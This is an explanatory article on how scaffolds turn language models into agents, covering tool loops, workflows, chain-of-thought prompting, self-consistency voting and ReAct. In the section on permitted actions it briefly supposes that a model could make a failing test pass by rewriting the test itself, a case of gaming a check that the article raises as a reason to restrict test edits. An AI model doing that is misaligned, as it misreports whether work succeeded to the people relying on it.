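# Scaffolded LLM agents: how prompting, tools and context management let language models act on their own

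## What a scaffold is and how it turns a language model into an agent

A language model agent consists of a language model, which takes in text and produces text, and a scaffold, which is ordinary software around the model. The scaffold sends the model a task, carries out whatever action the model's output names, such as opening a file or searching the web, and calls the model again with the result. It repeats this until the task is done or it reaches some limit. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way. Since 2025, many engineers have called the scaffold a "harness". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the idea as "agentic LLM = LLM + harness", where LLM stands for large language model.

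In September 2026, agents started over 40% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August, interactive agents at the company were working six times as many hours as employees.

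### What a language model does in one call

A language model is a neural network that, given a text, computes a probability for each possible next token. A token is the unit in which the network reads and writes, such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a punctuation mark. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. In the sentence "Leiden is beautiful in summer.", an example from Van Duijn and colleagues, a typical tokeniser keeps the last four words whole and splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". Using fragments is a compromise between whole words and single characters. A vocabulary of whole words would be impractically large and would still lack any word missing from the training text, while single characters would give the model several times as many tokens to process.

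The input text is called the prompt. Suppose it ends with "The test run produced one", and the network gives 60% to "failure", 30% to "error" and 10% to "warning". A small program draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the network again. This repeats until the network produces a token that marks the end or the output reaches a set length. The whole process, from the prompt to the last token of output, counts as one call.

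A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws a token other than the most likely one. At temperature T, the program raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the three probabilities above unchanged. At 0.5 they become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they become 47%, 33% and 19%. At 0, by convention, the program always takes the most likely token. At any temperature above zero, two runs of an agent on the same task can diverge at a single token and end with quite different results.

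The context window is the largest amount of text, in tokens, that the model can consider in one call. These models use a network design called the transformer, and in its standard form the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A large software project may not fit in the window, so a program or person has to select which parts to send.

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Van Duijn and colleagues describe it as a function that turns a prompt into an answer. A call doesn't change the network's weights, which are the numbers set during training. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because its software sends the earlier messages again with each new one. Likewise, anything an agent seems to remember from an earlier step is text that a program stored and put back into the prompt.

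### Scaffolds, tools and agents

The scaffold is all the software that builds prompts, runs tools, manages the context and decides when to call the model again. A tool is a function that the model's output can trigger, such as a web search, a calculator or a command line. They differ in that the scaffold calls the model, while the model calls the tool. Programmers distinguish similarly between a framework, which calls their code, and a library, which their code calls.

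A tool call is text that the model outputs in an agreed format, such as `read_file("dates.py")`. The scaffold recognises the call, runs the function for the model and adds the resulting text, called the observation, to the next prompt. Because every tool call passes through the scaffold, the scaffold can refuse a call or shorten its result.

The distinction between tools and scaffolds blurs when an agent keeps a file of notes. The file looks like a tool because the model writes to it and searches it through tool calls. But if the scaffold also reads the file to decide what goes in the next prompt, the file is part of the scaffold too. Nested systems blur the distinction further. A model with a large task may call a function that runs a second model in its own loop on part of that task. This loop is a tool for the first model and a scaffold for the second. The labels therefore only make sense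 relative to a particular model, and in a system with many layers it is simplest to apply them relative to the outermost model.

An agent is a model together with a scaffold that lets it choose and carry out a series of actions to complete a task. The term is much older than language models, and *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) starts from its traditional meaning of a system that perceives an environment and acts on it in pursuit of goals. The paper counts a system as an agent only if what it observes affects what it does next. A script that does the same thing whatever it observes doesn't qualify, however many steps it runs.

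One model can also be part of many agents. In *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses*, Grootendorst (2026) puts the same model into four open-source scaffolds and counts the results as four different agents. One scaffold, Pi, is deliberately minimal, while another, OpenClaw, connects to more than 30 chat channels and can start work on a schedule.

### The smallest agent loop

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, describes agents as "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". That loop takes about ten lines of code. The comments mark where the scaffold determines what happens.

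```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + task    # what to show
repeat at most 50 times:                             # when to stop
    output = model(context)
    context = context + output
    if output contains no tool call:
        return output                                # when to stop
    if the call is permitted:                        # what to allow
        observation = run(call)
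    else:
        observation = "not permitted"
    context = context + trim(observation)            # what to return
```

For example, a small Python project has 42 tests, one of which fails. The scaffold provides three tools: `run_tests`, `read_file` and `edit_file`. The task is to find the failing test, fix the cause and run the tests again.

On the first call, the context holds only the instructions, the tool descriptions and the task, and the model outputs a call to `run_tests`. The scaffold runs the tests and adds the report to the context. 41 tests passed, and one failed because `dates.py` returned 365 days for the year 2000 instead of 366. The second call sends all of this to the model, which outputs a call to read `dates.py`. The scaffold returns the file, which contains a function that treats a year as a leap year if it is divisible by 4 but not by 100. The function lacks the exception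 for years divisible by 400, such as 2000. The model's third output is an edit that adds this exception, and the scaffold confirms it in one line. The fourth is another call to `run_tests`, and all 42 tests pass. On the fifth call, the model writes two sentences about the change and makes no tool call, so the loop ends. The complete record of such a run, with the model's outputs and the observations in order, is called its trajectory.

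The model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to resend the whole context each time. Suppose the first prompt is 1,000 tokens long, the first test report (with the call that produced it) adds 300, the file 700, the edit 100 and the second report 50. The context is then 2,150 tokens long before the final message, but the scaffold has sent 8,550 tokens over five calls (1,000 + 1,300 + 2,000 + 2,100 + 2,150). Over hundreds of steps, resending earlier tokens comes to account for most of the bill, and eventually the context no longer fits in the window.

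The programmer made all of the design choices for the scaffold before the run began, and could have made each one differently. One choice was what to return to the model. The test report included the file name and the two numbers. If the scaffold had passed on only "1 failed", the model would have needed several more calls to locate the fault, and in a report of 10,000 lines the fault would have been hard to find.

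It matters which actions the scaffold allows. The model could also get 42 passes by changing the test to expect 365, unless the scaffold refuses edits to test files. Restrictions can also prevent accidental errors. While building a coding agent, Anthropic found that the model made mistakes with relative file paths after the agent had left the project's root directory. The mistakes stopped when its engineers changed the tool to accept only absolute paths.

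The loop ends when the model's output contains no tool call. A cap on the number of steps, which Anthropic describes as common practice, stops runs that would otherwise go on forever. The absence of a tool call is a crude test of completion. If the model had written its closing message straight after the edit, without rerunning the tests, the scaffold would still have accepted it. A stricter scaffold runs the tests itself before it returns anything, and some scaffolds pause at set points so a person can check the work.

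Scaffolds in real use are much larger than the loop above. Guo and colleagues divide a scaffold's work into observation, context, control, action, state, and verification together with governance. The loop has rudimentary versions of most of these, with a single growing text as its state, but it has no verification. TinyAgent, a teaching scaffold that Grootendorst co-wrote, fits memory, planning and sub-agents (separate model loops that handle part of a task) into around 600 lines of Python. The production systems it is compared with are much larger, partly because they have to handle guardrails and keep state across many sessions.

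### Workflows and agents

Many programs call a language model several times without being agents in this sense. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which the programmer sets the sequence of steps in code and the model fills in each step's contents, from agents, in which the model's outputs determine what happens next.

A workflow could handle the failing test instead of an agent. The programmer would write code that runs the tests, pastes the failing test and the file named in the report into a prompt, requests a corrected file, saves it, and runs the tests again. This takes one model call where the agent took five, and it follows the same steps every time. It would work for the leap-year fault. But if the cause were in a second file that `dates.py` imports, the workflow would have no step for opening that file, while the agent could read it.

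Developers combine a few standard workflow patterns. One call can write an outline, ordinary code can check it, and a second call can write the document. A first call can sort incoming questions and send the easy ones to a cheaper model. Several calls can review the same code for security flaws, each with a different prompt, and flag it if any of them finds a problem. One of Anthropic's patterns doesn't fit neatly into the workflow category. In it, a central model splits a task into parts, hands them to other model calls and combines the results. The programmer fixes this sequence, but the model decides how many parts there are and what each one is. It seems better to treat the difference between workflows and agents as one of degree, measured by how much the code leaves for the model to decide.

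Letting a model choose its steps as it goes is slower and more expensive, and errors can compound. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any failure ruins the task, a run of 100 steps succeeds only about 37% of the time. A good agent does better than this because it sees the results of its actions and can repair earlier mistakes. Agents therefore do best where feedback is reliable, as in coding, where automated tests can show whether a change worked. Anthropic advises starting with the simplest arrangement, often a single well-prepared call, and adding steps or autonomy only when they measurably improve the result.

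### Systems before ReAct

The loop took its now-familiar form with ReAct, an October 2022 method that alternates written reasoning with actions, but several earlier systems had already connected language models to external tools and robots. OpenAI's WebGPT (December 2021) answered questions using a text-only web browser. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 on recordings of people using the browser, so that it could produce commands to search, follow links and save quotations. The model wrote each command from a fresh prompt that summarized the session, and it lost anything the summary left out. MRKL (2022), from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, routed each query to a suitable module, such as a calculator or a database, with the language model as one module among others. Google's SayCan (2022) controlled a robot with a fixed list of skills. For each skill, it multiplied the language model's estimate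 of how likely the skill was to be a useful next step by a separately trained estimate of how likely the robot was to succeed at it from where it stood. The robot then performed the skill with the highest product. The language model received a list of the skills already performed, but not their results.

### Elicitation

WebGPT depended on further training. Much of the later work on agents relies instead on elicitation, which means getting a trained model to show abilities it already has without changing its weights. Guo and colleagues note that a better prompt can bring out a latent ability but cannot supply missing knowledge.

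A scaffold can supply some of what a model lacks. In the leap-year run, the model's training had to provide the rule about years divisible by 400. The scaffold provided the contents of `dates.py` and the test results, which training could not have contained. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a related case, the "knowing-doing gap", from experiments published in 2024 and 2025. Models could write a correct algorithm for a problem but then made mistakes when they worked through it step by step in text. Passing the algorithm to a Python interpreter avoids these mistakes because the interpreter executes it reliably.

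This makes it harder to determine what a model can do. If a model fails at a task with one prompt or scaffold, that is fairly weak evidence that it lacks the ability, because another prompt or scaffold might bring it out. Success is stronger evidence, though strictly it shows what the model and scaffold can do together. Sometimes adding a few words to the prompt of a single call is enough to elicit an ability, without tools or a loop.

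## Chain-of-thought and self-consistency: better reasoning from an unchanged model

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate reasoning steps that a language model writes before its answer. In 2022, researchers found that prompting a large model to write such steps could triple its score on school mathematics problems without changing its weights. Self-consistency, which followed within months, adds a vote in which the model answers the same question many times and a program returns the most frequent answer.

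### Worked steps in the prompt

A few-shot prompt contains a few solved examples and then a new question. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared two versions of such a prompt in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In the ordinary version, an example asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3, and gives only the answer, 11. The new question asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model wrongly answers 27.

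The other version changes only the example's answer, which now includes the working: 2 cans of 3 balls make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model follows the same pattern for the apples, writing that 23 - 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gets the correct answer.

Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples of this kind by hand and used the same eight on almost all of their mathematics tests. The best known of these tests is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. Google's PaLM 540B, which has 540 billion parameters (weights), solved 17.9% of the test problems when given ordinary examples and 56.9% when given worked ones. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that was trained further on such problems and paired with a second model trained to check its answers.

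The gains appeared only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with ordinary examples. The gains also varied with the difficulty of the problem, and were very small or negative on problems that need a single step. Wei and colleagues also read some of the chains written by another Google model, LaMDA 137B. Of 50 chains that ended in the right answer, 48 were sound and two reached it by luck. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 46% contained only a small slip, such as a calculation error or a missing step. The others had more serious faults, such as misunderstanding the question.

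In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed that worked examples are not necessary. They replaced them with one sentence, "Let's think step by step", placed where the answer would begin. Their method calls the model twice, which makes it a small workflow rather than an agent. The first call produces the reasoning. The second sends the question and the reasoning back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so that a program can extract the number.

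With a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, the different prompts gave these scores on GSM8K:

| Prompt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Question only | 10.4% |
| Eight examples without steps | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with steps | 48.7% |
| Eight examples with steps, plus the sentence | 51.5% |

The sentence alone raised scores far more than eight solved examples that didn't show their steps. But on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%.

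These are clear cases of elicitation. "Let's think step by step" contains no information about arithmetic, so the ability to solve the additional problems must already have been in the weights. Other researchers found that worked examples help even when their steps are wrong, which suggests that they mostly show the model what form its output should take. A small model presumably has less ability for the prompt to bring out.

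### Why written steps help

To produce one token, a transformer passes the text through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. Each layer works on the output of the one before. If the first output token has to be the answer, every calculation that depends on an earlier result has to fit within those layers. Writing out the steps gets around this limit because the model reads its own output. In the apple problem, the model needs only a subtraction to write "3". The 3 is then part of the text, and the next step is a single addition.

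Wei and colleagues tested two other possible explanations on LaMDA 137B. The first was that the model benefits merely from producing more tokens. When they prompted it to write a row of dots as long as the required equation before its answer, it scored about the same as with no steps. The second was that the steps help the model access relevant knowledge, in which case they might help even after the answer. A prompt that put the steps after the answer didn't help either. Both results fit the idea that the model uses the content of its earlier steps to work out the later ones.

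Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) later made this idea precise in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, which compares transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. They proved that a transformer that answers immediately and stores its numbers with a fixed number of digits can solve only problems that a circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. Such a circuit cannot tell whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. But a transformer that first writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. In the proof, the transformer writes one token per gate, looking up the gate's inputs in the earlier text and writing down the result. To check whether the number of ones is odd, for instance, it could write "odd" or "even" for each digit, using only the last word it wrote and the next digit.

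Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task much like following five cups while someone shuffles them repeatedly. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed at around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five positions. Transformers that wrote down the order after each shuffle could learn the task. Because worked steps also provide more information during training, the researchers trained other transformers to produce the same intermediate orders all at once, without reading any of them back. These did not solve the task well, so the benefit seems to come from reading the steps back, not only from the extra training information.

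The number of steps also matters. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) asked what a transformer gains when the number of steps grows with input length. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the length, so that an input of 1,000 tokens gets about 10 steps, the gain is slight, and they could not name a concrete problem where the extra steps would help. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can simulate any machine that reads symbols one at a time and has a fixed number of states, which is enough to track the shuffled cups. With a polynomial number of steps, such as the square or cube of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

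Longer chains of thought keep adding power, according to a theorem from November 2026. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that for any reasonable number of steps r, at least as large as the input's length n, allowing slightly more steps (r to the power 1.01, say) lets transformers solve problems that no transformer can solve in a number of steps proportional to r. Researchers could already show this for a very large increase, such as from r steps to r to the ninth power, by translating between transformers and ordinary computers. The new proof works by contradiction. If a small increase gave no new power, padding inputs with meaningless symbols would show that the next small increase gave none either, and so on up to the large increase, which is known to help.

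These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with ideal weights, but they don't guarantee that training will find those weights. Some of the claims that transformers can't solve certain problems by answering immediately also rest on unproved but widely believed conjectures about computation. The theorems also leave out the effect of a wrong step, which the model reads back as part of the text and builds on in later steps.

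### Taking a vote

One way to deal with faulty chains is to sample many of them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed the following procedure. A program sends the model the same chain-of-thought prompt several times at a temperature above zero, so that the chains differ. It extracts the final answer from each, for example by taking the number after "The answer is", and discards the reasoning. Then it returns the answer that occurs most often. If the m samples give the answers a₁ to aₘ, the result is

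**argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)**

where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if sample i gave the answer a and 0 if it did not. The sum counts the votes for a, and argmax picks the answer with the most votes. If five chains for the apple problem end in 9, 27, 9, 3 and 9, the program returns 9.

The idea is that a problem can often be solved correctly in several ways that lead to the same answer, whereas mistakes tend to lead to different ones. Wang and colleagues took 40 samples per question. On GSM8K, PaLM 540B's accuracy rose from 56.5% with a single chain at temperature zero to 74.4% with the vote. A version of GPT-3 improved by the same amount, from 60.1% to 78.0%. The much weaker UL2, with 20 billion parameters, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

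Wang and colleagues tried giving more weight to the chains to which PaLM assigned higher probabilities, adjusted for length. PaLM scored 74.1%, about the same as with equal votes, because it had assigned similar probabilities to all of its chains, including the wrong ones.

The best temperature depends on the number of samples. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* that raising the temperature, often up to about 1, makes a large vote more accurate even though individual answers get worse. With only a few samples, a lower temperature works better, because at a high temperature the votes are too scattered to show reliably which answer is most common.

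### When the majority is right

The arithmetic of voting is much older than language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a study of panels of AI judges, traces it to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five independent votes is right with probability 0.6. The majority is right if three, four or five of the votes are right:

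10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The vote therefore raises accuracy from 60% to 68%. If each vote is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 32%, so voting lowers accuracy.

With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win without a majority, as long as no wrong answer is more common. The table shows the chance that the vote returns the correct answer in four cases, with ties broken at random.

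| How the model's answers are distributed | 1 sample | 5 samples | 40 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers: right 60%, wrong 40% | 60% | 68% | about 90% |
| Two answers: right 40%, wrong 60% | 40% | 32% | about 10% |
| Right 40%, six wrong answers at 10% each | 40% | 60% | about 99% |
| Right 40%, one wrong answer at 50%, another at 10% | 40% | 39% | about 25% |

In the last two rows, a single sample is equally likely to be right, but the errors are scattered in one row and concentrated on one answer in the other. More samples make the outcome more certain, whether it is right or wrong, because the vote converges on the answer the model gives most often.

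A model's average score on a test can therefore be misleading about how much voting will help. For example, on a test of two-answer questions, a model might be right 90% of the time on each question in one half and 30% of the time on each question in the other. Its average is 60%, which corresponds to about 90% with 40 votes in the first row of the table. But a large vote gets nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong, so it scores about 50%, worse than a single sample.

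Another way to put this is that the votes are correlated across the test: if one sample gets a question wrong, the others are likely to get it wrong too. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of the share of correct votes,

**p(1 - p)/N × (1 + (N - 1)ρ)**

where p is the average accuracy, N the number of votes and ρ the correlation between any two of them. With ρ = 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. With any positive ρ, it never falls below p(1 - p)ρ. In the imagined test, ρ is 0.375. By this measure, 40 samples are worth about 2.6 independent votes, and no number of samples is worth more than 2.7.

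*Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (June 2026) gives an example of such shared errors. It tested Google's Gemini on questions about things that videos imply without showing them. A vote among three runs scored 77.38, compared with 78.54 for an ordinary single call. On the questions that Gemini got wrong, two or more runs often misread the scene in the same way, for example by counting one object twice because it appeared in two shots.

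Voting can hurt small models on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Voting hurt one model on 56.6% of the questions and the other on 65.7%. Knowing the best number of samples for each question in advance would have raised scores 14 to 17 points above a single sample, at least on the same data, but the researchers found no usable way to predict that number. In particular, agreement among the samples was a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

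Models that reason at length may be especially prone to agreeing on a wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested models with their reasoning mode switched on and off, over 74,944 samples. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Errors were therefore harder to detect from disagreement among answers, though this does not mean that reasoning made the models less accurate.

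### Choosing better than the majority

If the right answer is among the samples but isn't the most common one, a better selection rule might still find it. Most attempts weight the votes by some sign of confidence, with mixed results. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of method, test and model, and after statistical correction none beat a plain majority vote. The weighted votes picked the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time. One common signal, the probability that the model assigned to its answer, was higher for wrong answers than for right ones once reasoning was on.

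Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, had more success with a signal that requires additional sampling. They cut each chain off three quarters of the way through and had the model write the rest again. Chains that had reached a correct answer were more likely to reach it again. On a set of olympiad-level science problems, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B repeated correct answers 66.0% of the time and wrong ones 22.3% of the time.

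A vote can use this difference by giving extra weight to answers that reappear. If a question has two possible answers, a chain that changes its answer adds equally to both sides, so only chains that repeat their answer affect the result. With many samples, the right answer wins if its share of the original samples, multiplied by 66.0%, exceeds the wrong answer's share multiplied by 22.3%. The right answer therefore needs only about 25% of the samples, compared with more than 50% in a plain vote. The two rates are averages over many problems, so the threshold for any one problem will differ. Across 20 combinations of model and test, the method typically needed between a fifth and a quarter of the tokens that plain voting used to reach the accuracy at which plain voting levelled off.

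The results of Althoubi and of Iwase and colleagues do not necessarily conflict. Unlike computing a probability from the original chain, rewriting the end of the chain produces new evidence about how stable the answer is. But a model can repeat the same mistake after a restart, so it is too early to treat weighted voting as a general solution to shared errors.

Any rule that overrides the majority can also make answers worse. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) suggests counting "rescues", in which a wrong majority answer becomes right, separately from "regressions", in which a right one becomes wrong. A method with 10 rescues and 8 regressions has the same net gain as one with 2 rescues and no regressions, but it gets 8 answers wrong that users could have relied on before. The same applies to a separate verifier that picks among the samples.

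### What both methods are worth now

The prompt "Let's think step by step" has lost much of its purpose. Many models now write out their steps without being asked, because their training data is full of worked solutions. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) gives the example of Mathstral, a mathematics model that produced a complete and correct solution from the problem statement alone. Reasoning models go further, because reinforcement learning has trained them to write long chains of thought. Worked examples may even hinder them by imposing a format they would not otherwise use. The chain of thought itself still matters, because a transformer is limited in what it can compute before its first token.

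How much voting helps depends mostly on how much room a test leaves for improvement. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested two Gemini 2.5 models. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, 20 samples raised the small Flash-Lite model's score by only 0.4 points. On the mathematics test MATH-500, 15 samples raised the larger Pro model's score from 98% to 99.6% but used about 15 times as many tokens. Loo concludes that voting should be reserved for problems a model can't reliably solve in one attempt.

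That advice seems right, but the experiment is a weak test of voting. The model started at 98%, so it could gain at most 2 points. Its 1.6-point rise removed four fifths of the remaining errors, but that was only a handful of questions. Loo also had a second model choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so some of the losses at high sample counts could be that model's mistakes.

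Results on harder tests look quite different. Iwase and colleagues, writing in May 2026, measured how far plain majority voting could take several reasoning models:

| Model and test | One sample | Large vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 33.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT February 2026 (mathematics) | 58.9% | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 78.9% | 90.0% |
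| Nemotron3-30B, AIME 2025 | 90.2% | 96.7% |
| Ministral3-14B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 9.1% | 14.2% |

The gain in points is largest for a model that often, but not reliably, finds the right answer, and small for one that is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Most of the gain comes early. For GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, reaching three quarters of the possible gain took 45,000 tokens, nine tenths took 107,000, and 99% took 2.5 million. Loo cites a 2023 method that stops sampling once the answers have converged. It used up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy.

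The results in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) deserve less weight. The paper reports that voting over five sampled answers raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on GSM8K from 78% to 90% but lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 78% to 74.3%. PaLM with self-consistency had already reached 74.4% in 2022, so starting scores of 78% for two far stronger models suggest a fault in the set-up. Mehta limited each output to 1,024 tokens and took the last number in the text when there was no clear answer. Either choice could cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. The study also used only 100 problems, and 74.3% is not a possible score out of 100.

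A model can also use its tokens on one longer chain instead of many short ones. Voting doesn't add serial computation, because each chain starts from the beginning and never reads the others. This matters for problems that require written steps. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, constructed problems about whether points in a network are connected, for which one long chain can match exponentially many short ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers gave Google's Gemma3 12B long tasks that required it to keep executing simple steps. Voting among answers without written reasoning helped slightly, but far less than a chain of thought that used the same number of tokens.

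The comparison is closer for ordinary mathematics problems. *L1* (2025), a study of reasoning models trained to keep to a given length, found longer chains almost always better than voting for the same number of tokens, although voting still added more than 10% in some cases. A theoretical paper, *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), shows that when the budget is large, the better method is the one with the lower error floor, the error rate at which more computation stops helping. For voting, that floor is the share of questions on which most samples are wrong. In the paper's worked example, voting was better when the correlation between samples was 0 or 0.2, and longer thinking when it was 0.5 or 0.8. Voting also has a practical advantage because the samples can run at the same time, so the user doesn't have to wait longer.

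### Answers that a program can compare

A vote only works if a program can tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters. Wang and colleagues restricted their method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and noted that extending it to open-ended text would require a way to measure whether two texts agree.

An agent's actions are often open-ended in this way. In the leap-year example, one sample might add the missing exception for years divisible by 400, and another might replace the whole function with a call to Python's calendar library. Both edits are correct, but a simple count would treat them as different answers because their text differs. Five samples could easily produce five different edits with one vote each, leaving no winner. A scaffold could instead run the tests on each edit, which replaces the vote with a verifier.

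Voting on single actions is easier when there are only a few options, such as which of three files to open. But an agent's early actions are often meant to gather information, and several may be equally reasonable, so the most popular one is not necessarily better than the others. Voting is better suited to the end of a run, when several complete attempts have each produced a short answer, and some early agents combined it with the ReAct loop in this way. Until an agent acts, all of its samples come from the same weights and prompt, so if the model has a fact wrong, the votes will usually repeat the error.

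## ReAct: alternating written reasoning with actions

ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting") lets a model look things up partway through its reasoning. The model writes a short piece of reasoning, called a thought, and then an action. Its next thought can take the result of that action into account. In *ReAct* (2022), Yao, Zhao and colleagues tested this on PaLM 540B, the Google model used in the early chain-of-thought experiments.

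### A thought is an action that changes only the context

The formal version starts from a standard description of an agent. By step t, the agent has received observations o₁ to oₜ and taken actions a₁ to aₜ₋₁. Its context is the whole sequence:

**cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)**

The agent chooses its next action with a policy, π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives the probability of each action in a set A, given the context. Here the policy is a language model with fixed weights.

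ReAct enlarges the set of actions to

**Â = A ∪ L**

where L is the set of all possible pieces of text. A thought is an action âₜ taken from L. It does nothing to the environment and brings back no observation. It only lengthens the context, which becomes cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ). If an agent in a simulated house writes "The drawer is empty, so I should try the desk", nothing in the house moves, but "go to desk" becomes a more likely next action.

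*ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) measured how much written thoughts narrow a model's choice of actions. The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on 134 household tasks with and without thoughts, and calculated the entropy of its action probabilities. Entropy is zero when one action is certain and rises as more actions become about equally likely. It averaged 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. If the logarithms are natural, that is like going from 3.4 equally likely actions to 1.3. When the researchers inserted misleading thoughts into one run, inappropriate actions became more likely.

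Because L is unlimited, an agent starting from scratch would struggle to learn which texts are useful to write. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by using a model already trained on a huge amount of human writing and showing it a few examples.

### The prompt and the three Wikipedia actions

Two of ReAct's four tests involved looking up facts. HotpotQA consists of questions that each draw on multiple Wikipedia articles. FEVER consists of claims, and the model has to decide whether Wikipedia supports each one, refutes it or contains too little information. The model received only the question or claim, not the relevant articles.

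For the prompt, the researchers took six HotpotQA questions (three claims for FEVER) and wrote out a complete trajectory for each by hand. More examples did not improve the results. The trajectories use three actions:

- `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia article with that name. If there is no such article, it suggests five similar names.
- `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like the search function in a browser.
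- `finish[answer]` ends the run and submits the answer.

These actions are much weaker than the search systems that existed in 2022. The researchers wanted to imitate how a person uses Wikipedia, and to make the model work out what to search for.

One of the six examples asks about the Colorado orogeny, an ancient period of mountain building. Its eastern sector extends into a certain area, and the question is how high that area lies. This is the whole trajectory, in shortened wording:

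| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to find the area that the eastern sector reaches, then its elevation. | `search[Colorado orogeny]` | It was a period of mountain building in and around Colorado. |
| 2 | This doesn't mention the eastern sector, so I should look for it. | `lookup[eastern sector]` | The sector extends into the High Plains. |
| 3 | Now I need the elevation of the High Plains. | `search[High Plains]` | The name can mean either of two regions. |
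| 4 | I need the one in the United States. | `search[High Plains (United States)]` | From east to west, the land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet. |
| 5 | That range is the answer. | `finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]` | |

The fourth step shows why the alternation can matter. Nobody could have planned it at the start, because it became necessary only when the third search returned an ambiguous name.

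After the examples, the prompt gives a new question, and the model continues in the same format. Since the examples contain observations, the model would probably write its own, so the scaffold has to stop the output after each action and insert the real result.

In these two tests, a thought comes before every action. For longer tasks with many routine actions, Yao and colleagues wrote examples with only occasional thoughts and let the model determine when to write one.

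### Results on questions and claims

The researchers built the prompts for the other methods from the same examples. Deleting the thoughts produced an action-only prompt. Deleting the actions and observations produced a chain-of-thought prompt, and deleting all three left just questions and answers. PaLM 540B scored as follows:

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 28.7% | 57.1% |
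| Chain of thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Self-consistency (21 samples) | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Actions only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct, backing off to self-consistency | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Self-consistency, backing off to ReAct | 34.2% | 64.6% |

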